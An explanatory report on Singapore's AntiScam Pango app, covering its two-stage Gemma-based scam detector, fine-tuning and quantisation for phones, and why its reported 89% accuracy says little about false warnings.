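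The most relevant precedent is TraceTogether, GovTech's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. It was voluntary when it launched in March 2020, and kept a record of nearby phones on the user's own phone for 25 days. Ministers said the data was only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, Parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. By mid-2021, people needed the app or a matching token to enter shopping centres and many other public places.

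The episode shows that a voluntary app with local storage can become compulsory in practice, and that existing police powers may reach data the public thought was off limits. A pandemic is an unusual emergency, though, and nothing suggests that GovTech plans anything similar for Pango. Milder pressure is more likely, such as a bank asking customers to run the app before it allows large transfers, or refusing to refund a victim who had switched it off.

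GovTech could make its promises harder to reverse by publishing the code, commissioning regular audits, and asking Parliament to write the limits on reporting into law. It could also split Pango in two. One app would read the messages and have no permission to use the internet, and a second, much smaller app would send the reports that users approve. Outsiders would then only have to watch the smaller app to know what was leaving the phone. If a later version of the first app requested internet access, anyone could see that in its list of permissions.

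## How does the detector decide that a conversation is a scam?

The detector works in two stages. The first-stage filter, a lightweight program, checks each incoming message for signs of risk, and most messages need no further check. When the filter finds a risk, the second-stage model, a fine-tuned Gemma, reads a wider set of messages and judges whether the sender is manipulating the user. If a scam looks likely, the phone warns the user.

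This outline comes from Punto Informatico's summary of the DeepMind post, and Post Today gives the same steps in the same order. GovTech's help pages for Pango don't mention the two stages, so the beta could differ in detail.

| | First-stage filter | Second-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | On each incoming message | Only after the filter finds a risk |
| Input | The new message | A wider set of messages |
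| What it looks for | Signs of risk (no details given) | Manipulation, such as impersonation, time pressure, unusual requests or demands for one-time passwords |
| Output | Stop, or start Gemma | A verdict, which leads to an alert if a scam is likely |

### The first-stage filter

Engineers usually build a filter like this in one of two ways. The simpler is a list of suspicious words and patterns, such as "OTP" (one-time password), "transfer" or a shortened web link. A phone can check a message against the list almost instantly, but a scammer can get around it by writing "the 6 numbers" instead of "OTP". The other is to train a very small AI model on labelled messages to give each new message a risk score. The model can catch some rewordings that a list would miss, and it still needs far less computing than Gemma.

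The makers have not disclosed which kind they use. GovTech explains in Pango's *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?* that the app checks saved contacts' messages for "suspicious wording and links". This may describe the filter, Gemma or both.

Whatever its design, the filter should flag a message even on weak signs of a scam. A false alarm only makes Gemma run once unnecessarily, which the user never notices. But if the filter misses a dangerous message, Gemma never checks it, so Gemma's accuracy can't make up for the mistake.

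The filter has several chances to flag a long scam, though. Even if it misses the fake recruiter's first four messages, Friday's request for S$80 can still trigger it. Gemma can then read the earlier messages too, provided that Pango has kept them and includes them in the model's input.

### What Gemma looks for

According to Punto Informatico, the second stage is meant to recognise how a scammer manipulates someone, not just search for keywords or fraudulent links. *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026), in Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, Lianhe Zaobao, likewise describes an app that analyses the surrounding conversation.

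The two news reports from Italy and Thailand name four signals between them:

- **Impersonation.** The sender claims to be an official, for example. Gemma has no way to check who someone is, but it can pick up a mismatch between the claim and the behaviour, such as a police officer who wants a bank transfer.
- **Time pressure.** A deadline leaves the victim less time to think or to ask someone else.
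- **Unusual requests.** These are requests that don't fit the relationship, such as an employer charging an applicant a fee.
- **Requests for one-time passwords or financial details.** A bank sends a one-time password to confirm a login or payment. A scammer who already has the customer's other details may need only this code to take the money.

These signs are much stronger evidence of fraud in combination, particularly when they come from a stranger. None proves fraud by itself, because concert tickets do sell out and people in the same household share codes for streaming services.

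A common way to detect scams with a language model like Gemma is to put the messages in order, add an instruction to classify them, and run the model on the whole text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so the app can compare the probability of "scam" with that of "safe" and show an alert if the first exceeds a cut-off, called the alert threshold. The makers have not confirmed that they use this method.

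### Why two stages save battery

If a phone receives 200 messages in a day and the filter flags 3% of them as risky, Gemma runs 6 times instead of 200.

Suppose also that one run of Gemma takes 5 seconds and one run of the filter takes a hundredth of a second. Running Gemma on every message would take 1,000 seconds a day, or almost 17 minutes. With the filter in front, the total falls to 32 seconds, 30 for Gemma and 2 for the filter. All these figures are invented for illustration, since the makers have published no measurements.

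If *N* messages arrive in a day, the filter takes time *f* per message, Gemma takes time *G* per run and the filter passes a share *p* of messages, the total daily processing time is *N*(*f* + *pG*), compared with *NG* without the filter. Because *f* is tiny, nearly all of that time depends on *p*. A more sensitive filter that passed 20% of messages would start Gemma 40 times and take about 3 minutes and 20 seconds in total. That is six times as long as before, but still far less than running Gemma on every message would take.

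The saving matters because the phone does all the processing after the app downloads the model at installation, as GovTech explains in Pango's *How does the on-device AI work?*. Users would soon abandon an app that noticeably drained the battery.

### A false bank officer

In September 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) warned about scammers who pose as fraud investigators from DBS, Singapore's largest bank. They send messages about a pending transaction that needs urgent verification, with a fake hotline to call. Pango could not check those messages because they arrive through Apple's iMessage. In the invented version below, the scammer writes on WhatsApp from an unknown number and has already stolen the customer's card details.

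| Time | What the sender writes | Might it trigger the filter? | What the wider context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:02 pm | He is Daniel from her bank's fraud team. Is she free to talk? | Possibly, because of "bank" and "fraud" | Nothing yet |
| 2:04 pm | Someone is trying to spend S$2,400 on her card. Was it her? | Probably, because it mentions a card payment | The news of the payment comes only from a stranger who claims to be the bank |
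| 2:06 pm | He can stop the payment, but only in the next ten minutes. | Probably, because of the deadline | The man who brought the bad news is now hurrying her |
| 2:07 pm | She will receive a six-digit code. She should send it to him so that he can cancel the payment. | Almost certainly | A supposed bank officer is asking for a code that approves payments, under a deadline that he set himself |

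Any of the four messages might trigger the filter. If the second does, Gemma reads the first two together, which contain a claim to represent the bank but no request. Real banks also ask customers about suspicious payments, so a cautious model might not raise an alert yet. Each later message that triggers the filter would make Gemma run again on the longer conversation. By 2:07 the conversation contains impersonation, time pressure and a demand for a one-time password, so a useful model should raise an alert.

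The wider context can also keep an innocent message from triggering a warning. If a woman's husband writes, "Send me the code when you get it," the filter may well flag the message because its wording is close to Daniel's. But if he wrote a minute earlier that he was logging in to their shared streaming account, that is a good reason for Gemma not to warn her. It isn't proof, because a scammer who had taken over the husband's WhatsApp account could invent the same story. GovTech advises people to phone contacts who suddenly ask for money, a one-time password or urgent help, rather than reply in the chat, where a scammer may be answering.

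### Warning early or late

An alert at 2:02 would give the customer five minutes before the dangerous request, but it would be based only on a stranger's claim to work for a bank, which a real bank employee might also make. An alert at 2:07 would be based on very strong evidence but might come too late, because she could copy out six digits in less time than the phone needs to run the model.

Before Pango came out, GovTech described this dilemma in its interview with Jian Ming. It wrote that being too aggressive "generates false positives that erode trust", while being too cautious lets real scams through. GovTech was writing about its earlier anti-scam work, but the point applies at least as much to private chats, where a mistaken warning may be about a friend.

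The best time to warn a victim depends on how quickly they can lose money and how much more they could lose afterwards. Daniel needs only one code, so a warning after she has sent it is almost no help. In a job scam with growing deposits, a warning just after the first S$80 could still save the victim thousands. So it would make sense for the detector to warn on weaker evidence when someone claims to be from a bank than when someone offers a job.

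The open-chat gap is another reason to warn early. By 2:07 the customer is probably looking at the chat, so if Pango waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may arrive in a message it cannot read.

One compromise would be to show a mild notice at 2:04, reminding her she can call the number on the back of her card, and then a strong warning at 2:07. But GovTech's help pages describe only one kind of warning. Punto Informatico noted in October that nobody outside the project knew when in a conversation the system would raise an alert, and that is still true of the beta.

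### Standard and Enhanced Protection

Users can partly control how sensitive the app is. In Pango's *Will the app slow down my phone or drain the battery?*, GovTech describes two modes. Standard Protection offers "full scanning on any supported phone" and has little effect on the battery. Enhanced Protection is more sensitive to "subtler scams that avoid obvious keywords", but uses slightly more power and needs a newer phone with more memory.

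GovTech does not explain how the modes relate to the two stages. Standard Protection, the mode for older phones, probably analyzes the conversation as well as running the filter, since GovTech calls it full scanning and Radar Digital reports that the app requires at least 6 GB of memory, far more than a simple filter would need. Enhanced Protection probably loads a larger model or an additional one, because lowering a threshold would not take more memory.

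The description also suggests that Standard Protection depends partly on obvious keywords. This seems to conflict with the October account of a system that goes beyond keywords, and it means Standard Protection may miss patient scammers like the recruiter, whose messages contain few such keywords. Enhanced Protection is probably worth switching on for people whose phones support it, although extra sensitivity often brings more false alarms, which GovTech does not mention in its answer.

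### What the makers have not disclosed

The filter's design is the most important gap, because the filter determines what reaches Gemma. The design may also explain why Pango mainly recognises scams in English. Gemma models can handle many languages, but if the filter reacts only to English phrases, a scam in Mandarin or Malay would never reach the model. The limit could equally come from the fine-tuning examples.

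The makers also have not disclosed how many messages Gemma reads. It could be the last ten in the chat or everything from the past two weeks. GovTech does not say whether the model reads the message history that Pango stores for users. If it does, someone who chooses the shortest storage period for privacy may get weaker protection against scams that develop slowly. GovTech should tell users if that is the case.

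The alert threshold is also unknown, as is whether it changes with the type of scam or for saved contacts. It is unclear whether Pango warns again if the user ignores the first alert and the scammer continues.

It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because if scammers knew that Gemma read only the last ten messages, they could send ten harmless ones between the false introduction and the request for money. Secrecy will only slow them down, though, since they can install the app and experiment with it. GovTech could publish how early the detector raises an alert in typical test conversations without revealing how to evade it.

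### What the alert contains

Radar Digital reported that Pango's alerts come with reasons. In the bank example, a useful explanation would be that the sender claims to be from a bank and is asking for a one-time password. The customer can check both points against the chat. Reasons also help users recognize false alarms. For example, if an alert cites a request for money, the user can see that the request was from their landlord asking for the rent.

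The makers have not disclosed how the app produces these reasons. Gemma could write them, which would allow detailed explanations but also mistakes. The app could instead choose from a fixed set of sentences, which would be safer but less specific.

Pango alerts the user, who decides whether to check who the sender is, end the conversation or report the message. It does not block the sender or delete anything, partly because notification access lets an app dismiss a notification but not remove a message from inside WhatsApp. Leaving the decision to the user is also sensible because the detector makes mistakes, and automatic deletion could remove a genuine fraud warning from a bank. However, the protection then depends entirely on how people respond to the alert.

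In AntiScam Pango's *What should I do if a message is flagged as suspicious?*, GovTech advises users not to reply, click links or call any number in the message. Users who think it may be genuine should contact the organisation through its official website or hotline, or call a friend on a number they already have. They can also call the ScamShield helpline. GovTech tells users to treat an alert as "a prompt to slow down, not a guarantee", and to be just as careful when there is no alert.

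Reporting a message can protect other people, because the authorities can add a confirmed scammer to official blocklists, according to Pango's *What exactly gets sent when I report a message?*. The app masks any national identity number in the message before sending it. The report includes nothing from the phone except the message and the sender's details, which protects privacy but makes conversational scams harder to confirm. If the applicant reports the recruiter's request for S$80, the reviewer may receive only that message, without the four days of chat that made it suspicious.

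## How was Gemma trained for Singapore's scams and made to run on a phone?

Google and GovTech fine-tuned Gemma on anonymised scam reports and information about local fraudsters' methods, but not on citizens' private conversations, according to Punto Informatico. Post Today reported that the data came only from anonymised scam reports. News reports don't give the number of examples or name the agency that supplied them.

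A scam report can contain private messages, since a victim may hand over a whole chat. The promise therefore probably means that nobody collected chats from people who had not reported anything. Names, phone numbers and account numbers are fairly easy to remove from a report, but a long conversation is harder to anonymise when the victim mentions an employer, a child's school and surgery last March.

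### Why the examples have to be local

Siew reported that the local data will help Gemma spot people who impersonate Singapore's public institutions, banks and well-known figures. The model's general training should be enough to recognise a crude lottery scam without that data.

The model needs some idea of how real organisations behave. For example, most Singapore government agencies have sent their SMS under the single name "gov.sg" since July 2024. A text about a tax refund from an ordinary mobile number is therefore more suspicious in Singapore than in a country without such a rule.

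Local examples can also prevent false alarms. People in Singapore use PayNow to send money to a phone number, and they also use its name as a verb. A model trained on foreign scams might mistake "PayNow me $12 for lunch" for a demand to pay immediately.

### Where the harmless conversations came from

The model needs harmless conversations in its training data as well as scams, because if every example were a scam, it could get a perfect score by always answering "scam". The most useful harmless conversations are those that resemble scams, such as a real recruiter arranging an interview or a landlord asking for late rent. According to Siew, the model should be able to distinguish everyday conversations from "structured, high-pressure manipulation tactics".

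Scam reports contain few such conversations, and the team did not use private chats. That leaves several possible sources:

- Volunteers could donate chats, with the consent of the people they were writing to.
- Researchers have published some collections. The National University of Singapore has one with tens of thousands of text messages, but they are mostly single messages and more than ten years old.
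- Staff could write conversations themselves.
- A larger AI model could generate synthetic dialogues.

No public account of Pango mentions synthetic dialogues, so it is unknown whether the team used them. They are inexpensive to produce and don't expose anyone's private conversations, but they tend to be tidier than real chats, where friends send half-sentences, corrections and jokes about last week. If the harmless examples were synthetic and the scams were real, the model might partly learn to tell tidy text from messy text. It could then do well in the developers' tests but worse on people's phones. GovTech should disclose where the harmless examples came from, because they have a large effect on how often the app gives false alarms.

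### English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish

Radar Digital reported that the model initially recognises mainly scams written in English. In Singapore's 2020 census, about 48% of residents aged five and over spoke mostly English at home, 30% Mandarin, 9% Malay and 2.5% Tamil. Many who mostly speak another language at home also read English, and scammers often write in it, so the app is useful to more than 48% of residents. But older residents, who may have the most to lose, are less likely to use English.

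Other anti-scam services have had the same problem. The ScamShield Helpline's automated answers to simple queries were in English, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' parliamentary reply, *Whether Police Will Implement Multilingual Features for the Scamshield Helpline* (2025).

Many people also mix languages within a chat. Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, borrows words and grammar from Malay and several Chinese languages. The Cyber Security Agency uses Singlish in an anti-scam handbook written in English and Chinese (CSA, 2026). In the handbook, a character called Lim nearly transfers money to a fake government officer. When friends suggest checking, Lim replies, "No need lah, they called me directly."

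In that dialogue, the victim speaks Singlish. A scammer posing as an official would more likely write formal English or Mandarin. Since Pango mostly processes incoming messages, understanding Singlish may matter most for avoiding false alarms on messages from friends and relatives. For example, "Eh faster PayNow me leh, later the shop close" combines a request for money with time pressure, but it is a normal message from a friend in a queue. Singlish also matters when a scammer takes over a friend's account and copies the friend's style.

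Fine-tuning in English partly carries over to other languages because Gemma's general training covers many of them. A model that has learnt to spot a deadline paired with an unexpected fee in English will often spot the same pairing in Mandarin, though less reliably. GovTech could also translate its English examples, but this would miss scams aimed at one language group, such as threats to Mandarin speakers from fake Chinese police officers. To cover those scams, the team needs reports in the original language, and people may send fewer reports if the app rarely warns them in that language.

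### Which Gemma model it is

No public source gives the version or size of Gemma in Pango. Geewax and de Andrés refer to "lightweight on-device Gemma models", while Daws describes a single fine-tuned model. The plural could mean that Standard and Enhanced Protection use different models, or it could be loose wording.

Gemma models vary widely in size, which developers measure in parameters (here, the same as weights). The smallest, Gemma 3 270M from 2025, has 270 million. In the current generation, Gemma 4 E2B is small enough for phones. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that Google had made a version for the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones. Gemma 4 12B, with about 12 billion parameters, is meant for laptops.

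The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and "2B" refers to the roughly 2 billion parameters that do most of the calculation. Most of the rest are in large lookup tables with information about each word, which a phone can keep in slower storage and read from as needed.

Independent developers have already fine-tuned E2B to detect scams, so the idea is feasible. One example is *Bastion*, a project to protect older people from scam calls and SMS, built for a Google-themed programming competition. It has no connection with GovTech and is not evidence that Pango uses E2B.

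### Fine-tuning step by step

Developers usually fine-tune a model like this in six steps. The steps here use the example of the fake recruiter who asks for S$80, with invented probabilities.

1. **Prepare the conversation.** The developers put the messages in order and add an instruction, such as "Decide whether the sender is running a scam." Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
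2. **Get the model's verdict.** The model reads the tokens and gives the answer "scam" a probability of 20%.
3. **Measure the error.** The correct answer is "scam". The usual measure, called the loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. At 20% the loss is 1.61. At 80% it would be only 0.22.
4. **Adjust the weights.** For each weight it is training, the program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction.
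5. **Repeat.** The program does this for thousands of conversations, both scams and harmless ones, and usually goes through the whole set more than once.
6. **Check on new conversations.** The developers keep some examples out of the training. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on these, the model is memorising the examples, and the developers should stop.

The hardest decision is how to label unfinished conversations. The recruiter's chat is a scam from the first message, because he never had a job to offer. But if the developers label Monday's greeting "scam", they teach the model to flag honest recruiters, who write the same thing. If they use that label only from Friday's request onwards, the model will rarely warn anyone before then.

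*Bastion* uses three labels: "scam", "scam_partial" and "ham", which is programmers' slang for harmless messages. The "scam_partial" label is presumably for conversations with only some of the signs of a scam. GovTech has not published its labels.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a small model. In *Bastion*, it raised E2B's F1 score from 0.305 to 0.915 on 100 test samples. F1 combines the share of scams a model catches with the share of its scam reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the test was small, and its samples came from a public collection of AI-generated phone dialogues. Part of the gain may also have come simply from teaching the model what the three labels mean.

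### Low-rank adaptation

Changing every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, because the training program must also store each weight's latest correction and some running averages. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, is a common way to avoid this. *Bastion* used LoRA, but no source confirms that Google and GovTech did.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

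*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or 4,194,304 numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they contain 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a 2,048 by 2,048 grid, so training can still affect every number in *W*.

This method cannot change each number independently, because the overall change must be a combination of eight patterns. That is often enough to teach a model a narrow task such as classifying conversations, since the model can already interpret text, but it may be too little to teach it a language it handles poorly.

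Developers usually set *B* to zero at the start, so that *W′* equals *W* and training begins from the original model. After training, they can add *BA* to *W* permanently or store *B* and *A* in a separate file called an adapter. An adapter for a model with 200 matrices of this size would contain about 6.6 million numbers and take up about 13 MB at 16 bits per number.

A related method, QLoRA, saves more memory by compressing the original weights during training. The developer alicek0914 used QLoRA in *gemma4-scam* to turn E2B into a scam detector for SMS, email, call transcripts and text from pictures.

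### Fitting the model into a phone's memory

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Quantisation uses fewer bits. With 4 bits, only 16 values are possible, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Groups of weights share a scale that sets the distance between values. If that distance is 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

The memory needed for the weights is easy to estimate:

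bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

A model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits therefore takes about 1 GB.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.54 GB | 0.27 GB | 0.14 GB |
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 4.65 billion | 9.3 GB | 4.65 GB | 2.3 GB |

Real files are often larger, so the estimate of 1 GB for "a 2-billion-parameter model" can be much too low for a model with "2B" in its name. alicek0914's version of E2B has 4.65 billion parameters, because the lookup tables count too, and takes up 3.4 GB, or almost 6 bits per parameter. The format is nominally 4-bit, but it also stores the scales and keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Bastion*'s main file is about 3.2 GB.

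The phone also needs working memory for the conversation, and longer conversations need more. alicek0914 limits the input to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. That would easily cover the recruiter's five days of messages, but not three months of messages from an internet love scam.

Rounding makes a model slightly less accurate. One remedy is quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Bonggolto reported that Google had released versions of Gemma 4 trained this way, and that they need less memory but keep their quality. Fine-tuning changes the weights, however, so developers have to quantise the model again afterwards. They also have to test the compressed model, because a test of the 16-bit original would not show how well the version on people's phones works.

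### Which phones can run it

Radar Digital says AntiScam Pango needs at least Android 12, which came out in 2021, and 6 GB of RAM, the memory a phone uses to run programs. GovTech recommends 8 GB or more on its help page. The higher figure may reflect the needs of Enhanced Protection.

Android, the keyboard and the apps in use share the phone's RAM. If Pango loaded a 3.4 GB model in full, a 6 GB phone would have 2.6 GB left for everything else, and Android would probably start closing other apps, or Pango itself. An 8 GB phone would have 4.6 GB left, so this would be less likely. A 1 GB model would fit on either phone.

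This suggests that phones that only just meet the minimum requirements run something smaller than a fully loaded E2B, but it does not prove it, because a phone can leave E2B's tables in storage. Pango could also load the model into memory only when the filter finds a risk and remove it afterwards, though this would add a short delay.

Google reported in 2025 that Gemma 3 1B, a 529 MB model with a billion parameters, could read up to 2,585 tokens per second on a high-end phone. At that rate, it would read a 500-token chat in about a fifth of a second. Larger models and cheaper phones are slower, and there are no published timings for Pango. Writing is much slower than reading because the model produces one token at a time, so a written explanation of an alert takes longer than a one-word verdict.

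Speed also depends on the phone's chip. Google's version of E2B for Pixel phones would not help someone with a Samsung or a Xiaomi, so GovTech needs a version that runs acceptably on many brands.

The detector's requirements leave out many people with old or cheap phones. ScamShield's *System Requirements* lists Android 10 as enough for call blocking and no requirements for checking or reporting a scam. Comparing a number with a list takes very little memory. ScamShield's lower requirements are another reason for GovTech to keep it as its main recommendation.

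### How the model keeps up with new scams

GovTech says in its help answers for AntiScam Pango that "new scam tactics appear constantly". Siew reported that the model will be trained continuously to adapt to them. This almost certainly means that the developers will train new versions on their own computers from time to time. Each phone is unlikely to learn from its owner's chats, because training a model takes far more memory than running it, and neither partner has described such a feature.

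For each new version, the developers would need to collect and label examples of the new scam, fine-tune the model on them, then quantise it, test it and send it to users. They would also have to include older scams in the training data, because a model trained only on new material tends to get worse at what it could do before.

Reports that users choose to send from Pango are an obvious source of example conversations. The optional analytics can show that a type of scam is becoming more common, but they contain no message text to use as examples. ScamShield may be another source. According to Open Government Products' *Feature work & Initiatives*, the ScamShield team has begun sharing data from scam reports with the GovTech team behind SATIS, a system for combating scam websites. The ScamShield team has also set up alerts for emerging scams, such as scammers imitating Singapore Customs on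 iMessage. It is not public whether any ScamShield data reaches Pango's developers.

Pango's own reports are limited as training data because each contains a single message without the earlier chat, and users report scams, not ordinary conversations. When Pango wrongly flags a landlord's message, the tenant can press "Mark as Safe", but that correction stays on the phone, so GovTech never receives the message, which would be an ideal harmless example. Pango could ask users to donate wrongly flagged messages, just as it lets them report scams.

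GovTech's reviewers also have to watch for false reports. A scammer could report hundreds of genuine bank messages as scams, hoping the next version would flag them and users would stop trusting the warnings.

Pango downloads its model at installation, but GovTech does not explain whether the app fetches later versions automatically or how often they will appear. Sending a new 3 GB model every month would be a nuisance for people with limited mobile data. If the developers used LoRA and kept the adapter separate, they could send only the adapter, which might be about 13 MB.

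Updating a model will probably always take longer than adding a number to ScamShield's blocklist. But the model needs updates less often than the blocklist, because it can recognise an old trick from a new number or in new words. It will be weakest in the first weeks of a scam that uses a new trick.

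## How accurate is it, and how many of its warnings would be false?

Post Today reported that the detector is 89% accurate. No false alarm rate is publicly known, so nobody outside the project can work out how many of its warnings are false. Depending on what the 89% measures, false warnings could outnumber true ones by more than a hundred to one or make up only about one warning in nine.

### Where the 89% comes from

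Post Today reports that the detector is 89% accurate in alerting users and identifying scammers. The article does not name a source for the figure, describe a test or say whether the figure applies to the first-stage filter, to Gemma or to both. No other known report on the project gives the figure.

The percentage may come from the October announcement. Much of the article matches other accounts of that announcement, including the two stages and the training on anonymised scam reports. But Punto Informatico, which lists the DeepMind post by Geewax and de Andrés as its source, wrote that Google had not yet given detailed figures on effectiveness or false alarms. The announcement could still have included a single percentage with no explanation.

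The 89% figure could also come from the launch on 4 November. Post Today published its article that afternoon, and it already named the messaging services Pango covers. Either way, the figure probably came from Google or GovTech, because hardly anyone else could have tested the model by then. It remains second-hand until one of them publishes and explains it.

The Thai article uses the term *khwam maen yam*, which can mean either accuracy or precision, and these are different measurements.

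### What the number could measure

| Measure | Definition | What 89% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | The detector is wrong about 11 conversations in 100 |
| Detection rate | Share of real scams that the detector flags | It misses 11 scams in 100 |
| Precision | Share of warnings that concern real scams | 11 warnings in 100 are false |

The share of scams caught, the share of verdicts that are correct, and the share of warnings that concern real scams can all be 89% in the same test. Suppose the developers test the model on 500 scams and 500 harmless conversations, and it flags 445 of the scams and 55 of the harmless ones. It has caught 445 of the 500 scams, 890 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct, and 445 of its 500 warnings concern real scams. The false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 11%.

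Other detectors could reach 89% accuracy on the same test while making very different mistakes. One might catch all 500 scams but wrongly flag 110 of the 500 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 22%. Another might give no false alarms but miss 110 scams, catching only 78%. Most people would rather have the second one on their phone, but they couldn't identify it from the accuracy figure alone.

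Accuracy is even less informative in everyday use because scams are rare there. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, an app that never warned anybody would be 99.9% accurate. An app with 89% accuracy would be wrong about one conversation in nine, and users would probably uninstall it within a week. GovTech says in its help answers for AntiScam Pango that the AI will "occasionally misjudge a harmless message", which suggests a much lower error rate. So the 89% more likely comes from a laboratory test set with a much higher proportion of scams than a normal phone receives.

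### Why rare scams lead to many false warnings

Suppose, for illustration, that people using the app have 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them scams, and that the detector catches 89% of the scams. It would then give 890 true warnings. The number of false warnings depends on how often it flags the other 999,000 conversations.

| False alarm rate | False warnings | True warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
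| 11% | 109,890 | 890 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 890 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 890 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 890 | 90% |

The top row shows the detector from the balanced test, with the same error rates. Its precision was 89% when half the conversations were scams, but it falls to 0.8% when one in 1,000 is. At that rate there are 999 harmless conversations for every scam, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false warnings than correct ones.

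The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate (the share of conversations that are scams), is:

precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When scams are rare, reducing the false alarm rate *f* improves precision far more than increasing the detection rate *d*. If the detector in the second row caught every scam instead of 89%, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting its false alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to 47%.

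The base rate of one in 1,000 is a guess, and precision depends heavily on it. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 90% if one conversation in 100 were a scam, and about 8% if it were one in 10,000. Police statistics don't provide this rate because they count people who reported a scam, not everyone who received a scam message. The rate also varies between users. Someone who has just posted a CV on several job sites will hear from more fake recruiters than someone who only chats with relatives.

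Pango also checks messages from saved contacts, which lowers the base rate of scams among the messages it checks. Most chats with friends and family are harmless, so checking them can add false alarms while rarely catching a scam. Scammers can hijack a contact's account, but it would still make sense for the app to require stronger evidence before warning about a saved contact, if it does not already.

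A detector with low precision can still show each user few false warnings. If each chat counts once a month, someone with 20 active chats a month has 240 a year. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that person would see a false warning about once in four years, even though more than half of all warnings would be false. At a rate of 11%, they would see about 26 a year. GovTech should therefore publish the number of false warnings per user as well as the precision.

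### How the errors of the two stages combine

A scam has to get a reaction from both the filter and Gemma before the user sees a warning. If the filter passes 95% of scams to Gemma, and Gemma flags 89% of those, the detector catches:

0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.85

If the filter misses 50 of 1,000 scams and Gemma catches 89% of the other 950, Gemma misses about 105 and users get a warning in about 845 cases. These numbers are also invented, except the 89%, which comes from Post Today and may not refer to Gemma. If the 89% describes the whole detector, it already includes the filter's misses.

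The calculation assumes that the app receives every message, but it misses some, such as those in muted or open chats. If the app received enough of the conversation in only 80% of scams, it would catch 68% of all scams instead of 85%. A laboratory test that feeds complete conversations into the model would not show this drop.

Using two stages also reduces false alarms, because both stages must misclassify a harmless conversation to trigger a warning. Suppose the filter passes 3% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 29,970, and Gemma wrongly flags 11% of those. That makes about 3,300 false warnings, compared with 109,890 if Gemma had checked every conversation with the same error rate. Precision rises from 0.8% to about 20%.

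This is probably too optimistic. The harmless conversations that pass the filter are the ones that look most like scams, such as a landlord chasing the rent or a bank asking about a payment, and they will be harder for Gemma to classify correctly than a chat about dinner. If it wrongly flagged 30% of them, it would give about 9,000 false warnings and its precision would be below 9%. The developers therefore need to test Gemma on harmless conversations that triggered the filter, because a false alarm rate measured on randomly chosen chats would be misleading.

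### One conversation, several verdicts

Lianhe Zaobao reported that Pango links successive messages from the same sender and evaluates them together. If Gemma runs again each time a new message triggers the filter, it evaluates a long chat many times, and one wrong result is enough to cause a false warning.

With a false alarm rate of 1% per run, the chance of at least one false warning in 20 runs on the same harmless chat would be:

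1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The 18% figure would hold only if the runs were independent, which they aren't. A model that correctly classified a tenant's chat with her landlord on Monday will probably classify it correctly on Tuesday too, so the real figure should be lower than 18%, though it will still be higher than 1%.

If Gemma runs six times a day on harmless chats, as in the earlier battery example, it produces 2,190 verdicts a year. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per run then means about two false warnings a year, whereas 0.1% per conversation meant one every four years. Anyone who publishes a false alarm rate for the detector has to explain whether it is per run or per conversation.

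Repeated verdicts help with real scams, because a model that misses the first suspicious message may catch the third. But testing the model on the complete conversation, including the request for money, makes the task as easy as it can be. The fake recruiter's chat is much easier to classify on Friday evening, after he has asked for the S$80, than on Thursday. A model that detects 89% of scams from finished conversations could detect far fewer before the victim pays.

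Pango links messages by sender, so it could also miss scams in group chats if it reads each member's messages separately. In a fake investment group, for example, one member plays the mentor and others pretend to have made money. Each member's messages may raise little suspicion alone, even if the whole conversation makes the deception clear. The reports do not explain how the app handles groups.

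### What research on similar detectors has found

Tests of language models on several related tasks suggest that a small model can learn to recognise familiar kinds of scam. The results are less conclusive about false alarms and about long conversations written by AI.

Lin, Liu and Fan (2025), in *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*, tested models of about 3 billion parameters, which is close to what a phone can run. The models were poor at spotting phishing emails until the researchers fine-tuned them on examples with explanations and combined the predictions of several models. They then came close to the performance of larger models and also did well on collections of emails not used in training. This is encouraging for Pango, but a phishing email usually contains the whole trick in one text, while a conversational scam spreads it over days.

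A detector can be highly accurate and still give many false warnings. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Ikram, Basta and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on spam SMS and found that fine-tuning made them harder to fool with deliberately altered messages. After fine-tuning, Mixtral, a model much too large for a phone, was 98.6% accurate and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless messages. But a 2% false alarm rate would produce almost 20,000 false warnings in the illustrative million conversations. That rate might be acceptable for sorting SMS from strangers, many of which are spam, but it would be far too high for private chats.

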